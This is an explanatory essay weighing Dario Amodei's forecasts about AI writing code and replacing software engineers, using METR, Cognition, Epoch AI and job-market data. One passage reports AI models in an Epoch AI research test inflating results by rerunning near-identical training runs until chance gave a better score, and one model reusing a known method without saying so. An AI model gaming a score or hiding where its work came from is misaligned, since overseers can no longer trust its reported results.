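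The best outside estimate measures Anthropic's progress rather than its engineers' productivity. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have sped up less. The estimate is also uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, according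 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

It would be a mistake to conclude that eight times the code made Anthropic only twice as fast. The code figure compares 2026 with 2024, while METR compared one year with the year before it. They also measure different things. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' output:

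1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that number, so four to nine times.
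3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. The calculation depends heavily on assuming that only the researchers' work sped up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster will also buy them more computing power for experiments. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after allowing for the extra computing power. If that is right, AI's direct help to the researchers was smaller than Cotra's estimate of ten times.

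Tadepalli borrows a formula from Greenblatt in which progress in methods is proportional to labour to the power 0.55, times experimental computing power to the power 0.45. With the same computing power, eight times the labour would make that progress only about 3.1 times as fast. Eight times the code almost certainly amounts to less than eight times the labour.

### The verdict on each claim

| Whose code | 90 percent by 10 September 2025 | Essentially all by 10 March 2026 |
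|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code | False, probably about half | Not reached, probably 70 to 90 percent |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Close, and possibly true | Close, but nobody published a measurement |
| All code | False by a wide margin | Almost certainly not reached |

The 90 percent claim was wrong on both of the readings most people would have in mind. Amodei can defend it only by counting Anthropic's throwaway scripts, which he didn't mention at the Council. AI seems to have taken about 18 months to reach 90 percent of merged code, rather than the six he allowed.

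The twelve-month claim is harder to fault, because he said only that it "may" happen. AI wasn't writing essentially all of the code in March 2026, even at Anthropic. But the possibility was worth raising, since some Anthropic engineers had already stopped writing code by hand, and the whole company was probably close to that point by the autumn.

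## How much of the programmer's remaining work AI has taken over

In March 2025 Amodei said only that AI would "eventually" do the work he was leaving to the programmer. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said AI could do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do within six to twelve months. Fortune reported that he meant the work from start to finish. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year* dates the remark to 20 January, so the forecast period runs from 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027. Evidence up to early December covers all but the last six weeks of that period.

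AI could do "most" of an engineer's work while people kept a part in each of the five remaining tasks. The second half of the caveat would be fulfilled only if AI did "all" of the work, and perhaps not even then, because Amodei told Patel soon afterwards that a product's grand vision was the company's job rather than the engineer's. Small (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*, reported that Amodei wasn't completely certain of the pace. But Small opened the article by saying Amodei believes engineers "may soon be an extinct species", which turns a forecast about tasks into one about jobs, as much of the 2025 coverage had done.

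### Deciding what to build

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had not written any code himself for more than six months when Casey Newton interviewed him in May 2026 for Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. He told Newton that coding is "solved" for the kind he does, on fairly new and simple codebases, a qualification people often leave out when they quote him. He said the model still makes mistakes on the much bigger and more complicated codebases of customers such as NASA. He also said that coding was only ever part of the job, and that Anthropic's engineers now have more time for the rest, which is talking to users, coming up with ideas, debugging and planning.

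Cherny has handed over a little of that too. Every 30 minutes an automated routine collects what people are posting about Claude Code on X and Threads. He reads the posts and answers many of them himself, because he enjoys it and thinks listening to complaints is the only way the product improves. He didn't say the routine proposes features, which would be much closer to deciding what to build.

Cherny's story about the first prototype shows how the work is usually divided between programmer and AI. He asked Claude what music he was listening to, and it wrote a small program in AppleScript, a language he doesn't know, to get the answer from his music player. Claude chose a method he wouldn't have thought of, but he chose the question and saw that the toy might become a product.

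People also still have to specify what the work requires. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, reports in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications but struggle to infer what a user wants when the request is informal. As an example of a careful specification, Cognition quotes a benchmark task that asks for a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions require a 5,000-fold speed-up on certain inputs, and whoever wrote them also had to decide which features to leave out and how to treat values that Python considers equal.

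The person who decides what to build may no longer be a programmer. Cherny said that most of the winners at two Anthropic hackathons in 2026 were not professional engineers, and that they included an electrician, a doctor and a carpenter. On his own team, the manager, the product manager and the designer all produce code. Amodei said in his caveat that "the programmer" would specify what to build. People still do this, but more of them come from outside programming.

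Research is a harder test of whether AI can find something worth doing. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new way of training language models. It compared the results with a method humans had recently invented, which neither model had seen and which trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent ignoring how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

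Both models also inflated their results by repeating near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Newer models did better, but the human method was probably already in their training data. GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest, had partly rebuilt that method without mentioning it. The newer models still fell short of the original, so both having the idea and carrying it out were difficult.

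Epoch AI's test is only weak evidence that people will keep deciding which products to build. Research and product work both start with an open question and many plausible directions, most of them bad. The test was easier in one way, because the models had a score to improve and people choosing an app don't. But it was harder in requiring original research, since plenty of good software applies a familiar idea to one company's paperwork. I expect AI to manage that kind of software sooner.

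*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that separates engineering from judgement more cleanly. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. This is what we would expect if the first half of the caveat is right, though two papers are a tiny sample.

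### Overall design

In September 2025, the month Amodei's first deadline passed, Armin Ronacher wrote that AI was writing 90 percent of his code while he supplied the design judgement. Ronacher is an experienced programmer who created Flask, a popular Python tool for building websites. In his case, the 90 percent claim and the first half of the caveat were both true.

Agents can now work alone for far longer. Cherny said that Claude Code could once run for about 30 seconds before going wrong, but that by May 2026 he had hundreds of agents, and sometimes thousands, working for 5 to 20 hours every night. An agent that works all night makes many design decisions that nobody reviews at the time. But Cognition reported in October 2026, based on its experience with Devin, that models still struggle to anticipate the long-term consequences of their changes and that people have to step in. Cognition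 sells a coding agent, so it has little reason to exaggerate that weakness.

AI does much better at design when people have already set the goal and the measure of success. For a benchmark called FrontierCS 2, researchers at Berkeley took the code behind 48 published computer science papers, deleted the part that implemented each paper's main idea, and asked agents to write something better in five hours. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original code in 28 cases. The agents had no internet access, though some of the papers may have been in their training data. AI can now often design a component that beats a known score, but there is much less evidence that it can design a whole system that colleagues can still maintain in five years, which is harder to score.

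### Fitting in with existing code

Code can pass every test and still be unwelcome in a project, for instance because it duplicates something already there. METR (2026) found that maintainers, the people who look after a project, would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The agents had no chance to respond to feedback, which a human programmer would have had.

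Cognition built its FrontierCode benchmark around the maintainer's decision whether to accept a change. For the second version, more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task turning work from their own projects into tests. An agent has to get the code working, make sensible design choices and notice things that nobody mentioned. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place and similar code nearby has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

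When Cognition launched the benchmark on 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5 percent. In November Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The score is a weighted total of many criteria, and a change that fails an essential one gets zero, so 49.1 percent doesn't mean that maintainers would accept half of the model's changes. A model could score about 49 percent by doing half of the tasks perfectly and failing the rest, or by meeting every essential criterion and about half of the others by weight.

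The FrontierCode score also measures what an agent manages without correction. At Anthropic, where Claude now writes most of the code, people and other AI systems can send a change back until it fits the existing code. AI has therefore taken over much of the work of fitting new code into old, though people still catch some of what it misses. FrontierCode also gives AI companies the kind of measurement that Amodei expects them to use to automate the programming tasks people still do.

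### Judging security

Until recently, most teams wanted a person to approve every change before it was merged. *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), published on 23 November, describes a product Anthropic is selling in beta that reviews pull requests, fixes problems and can approve routine changes by itself. The team writes a policy that defines which changes are routine and which need a person's approval. Anthropic warns that the product may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

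Anthropic supports the idea with figures from its Claude Code team, which uses Claude's review as one layer of a broader process. From June to September, the team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it later reversed fell by more than 40 percent. That is a good result, although twice as many changes with a 40 percent lower reversal rate would still mean 20 percent more reversals. The figures are also poor evidence about security, since a team can't reverse a change because of a vulnerability that nobody has noticed.

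Mathematical proof can give much stronger assurance than review. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A computer can check these proofs line by line. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Experts used to need years for such work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

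A proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. For one library, Claude proved that certain test programs couldn't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. An app built on that library could still show one patient another patient's records if its access rules were wrong, because the proof doesn't cover those rules. Amodei expected programmers to still supply "some common sense" about whether a design is secure. AI can now do much of the checking, but people still write the approval policy and have to decide which dangers matter.

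### The Davos forecast with six weeks left

AI clearly isn't doing all of a software engineer's work. It plausibly does "most" of it for someone like Cherny, who has simple codebases and agents running overnight, but probably not for an engineer on one of the large, complicated systems he mentioned.

Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects, support the same conclusion. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models scored 65 percent in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested a month later, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. These aren't mainly software engineering tasks, but they also require gathering context and working out what a colleague wants. "Most" may therefore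 come true for some engineers by 20 January, but "all" would require remarkable progress in the remaining six weeks.

### Demand for programmers

Amodei expected programmers to become more productive for as long as AI couldn't do some of their work. Anthropic's own staff report large gains, and hiring figures suggest that higher productivity has not yet made experienced engineers redundant. US job postings for software developers have risen by nearly 15 percent since Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, while postings overall fell by 7 percent. These figures come from the research arm of the job site Indeed, as summarised in DoNews' automatically generated brief *AI兴起推动美国高级软件开发岗增长15%* (2026). If employers really are hiring more engineers while each one produces more, demand for software must be growing faster than productivity.

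Senior positions accounted for 71 percent of the growth between May 2025 and May 2026, and AI-related positions for 37 percent, with some positions counted in both groups. Some of the AI-related jobs exist because companies are spending heavily on AI rather than because AI made programmers more useful, and they could disappear if the spending stops.

Beginners are doing much worse. Employment among developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 20 percent, a contrast that Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) puts in its headline. The drop fits Gans's point about automating the less expert tasks first. But companies often cut junior hiring first when money is tight, so the gap between young and older developers doesn't prove that AI is the cause. Chain of Thought's *Is AI taking software engineering jobs?* (2026) notes that researchers who found young workers falling behind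 in occupations exposed to AI do not yet attribute the pattern to AI.

Pallás (2026) points out in *Good Night, and Good Luck* that software job postings peaked before ChatGPT existed. AI chatbots therefore can't have started the decline. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom more likely started it, though AI could still have made it worse or slowed the recovery for beginners.

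AI has made looking for a job harder in a way that has little to do with programming. Chain of Thought cites figures showing that applications have risen by 239 percent since ChatGPT appeared, while 75 percent fewer reach the hiring stage. If the second figure refers to the share of applications that succeed, hires fell by only about 15 percent, because there were 3.39 times as many applications, each a quarter as likely to succeed. Those lower odds would feel to an applicant like a collapse in demand.

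Students seem pessimistic about how much work AI will leave for programmers. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18 percent of their students and graduate programmes 27 percent. Journalists blame AI and the loss of entry-level jobs. But enrolment doesn't show what employers will need when today's students graduate, and graduate programmes also depend on foreign students, who may have stayed away for other reasons.

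The newest figures are less favorable for engineers than Indeed's. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, found in November that demand for engineers at technology companies had stalled, while demand for product managers was growing and demand for designers was at a record low. This doesn't contradict Indeed's data, which cover all kinds of US employers and a longer period. The growth for product managers fits the idea that deciding what to build becomes more valuable as code gets cheaper to produce. But designers also help decide what a product should be, and demand for them has fallen, so that idea can't fully explain the figures.

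### A last mile, or a hundred times more builders

Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, expects people to keep a "last mile" of work that software can't do. According to Newton, Levie doesn't expect jobs to disappear. The evidence so far supports him, since people still contribute to all five remaining tasks. But it can't show that this work will always need people. In March 2025, people still did a good deal of debugging and code review that agents now do.

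Cherny thinks the title "software engineer" will disappear even as more people do the work. *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'* (Munis, 2026) reported his suggestion in February 2026 that the title could be gone by the end of the year. By May he was saying that it could start to disappear by then, replaced by something like "builder". He expected some companies to need fewer engineers and others many more, and predicted that in three years 100 times as many people would be writing code or using agents to write it. The rise in postings for software developers makes the February forecast look wrong. The May forecast is harder to test, because people can keep the title while their jobs change.

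Levie and Cherny both expect plenty of work for people over the next few years, so they disagree less about that period than Newton's framing suggests. They differ more about what comes later. Cherny told Newton that if the current trend continues for long enough, there is a version of the future in which "the idea of jobs doesn't make sense anymore". That is much closer to the second half of Amodei's caveat than to the idea of a permanent last mile of human work.
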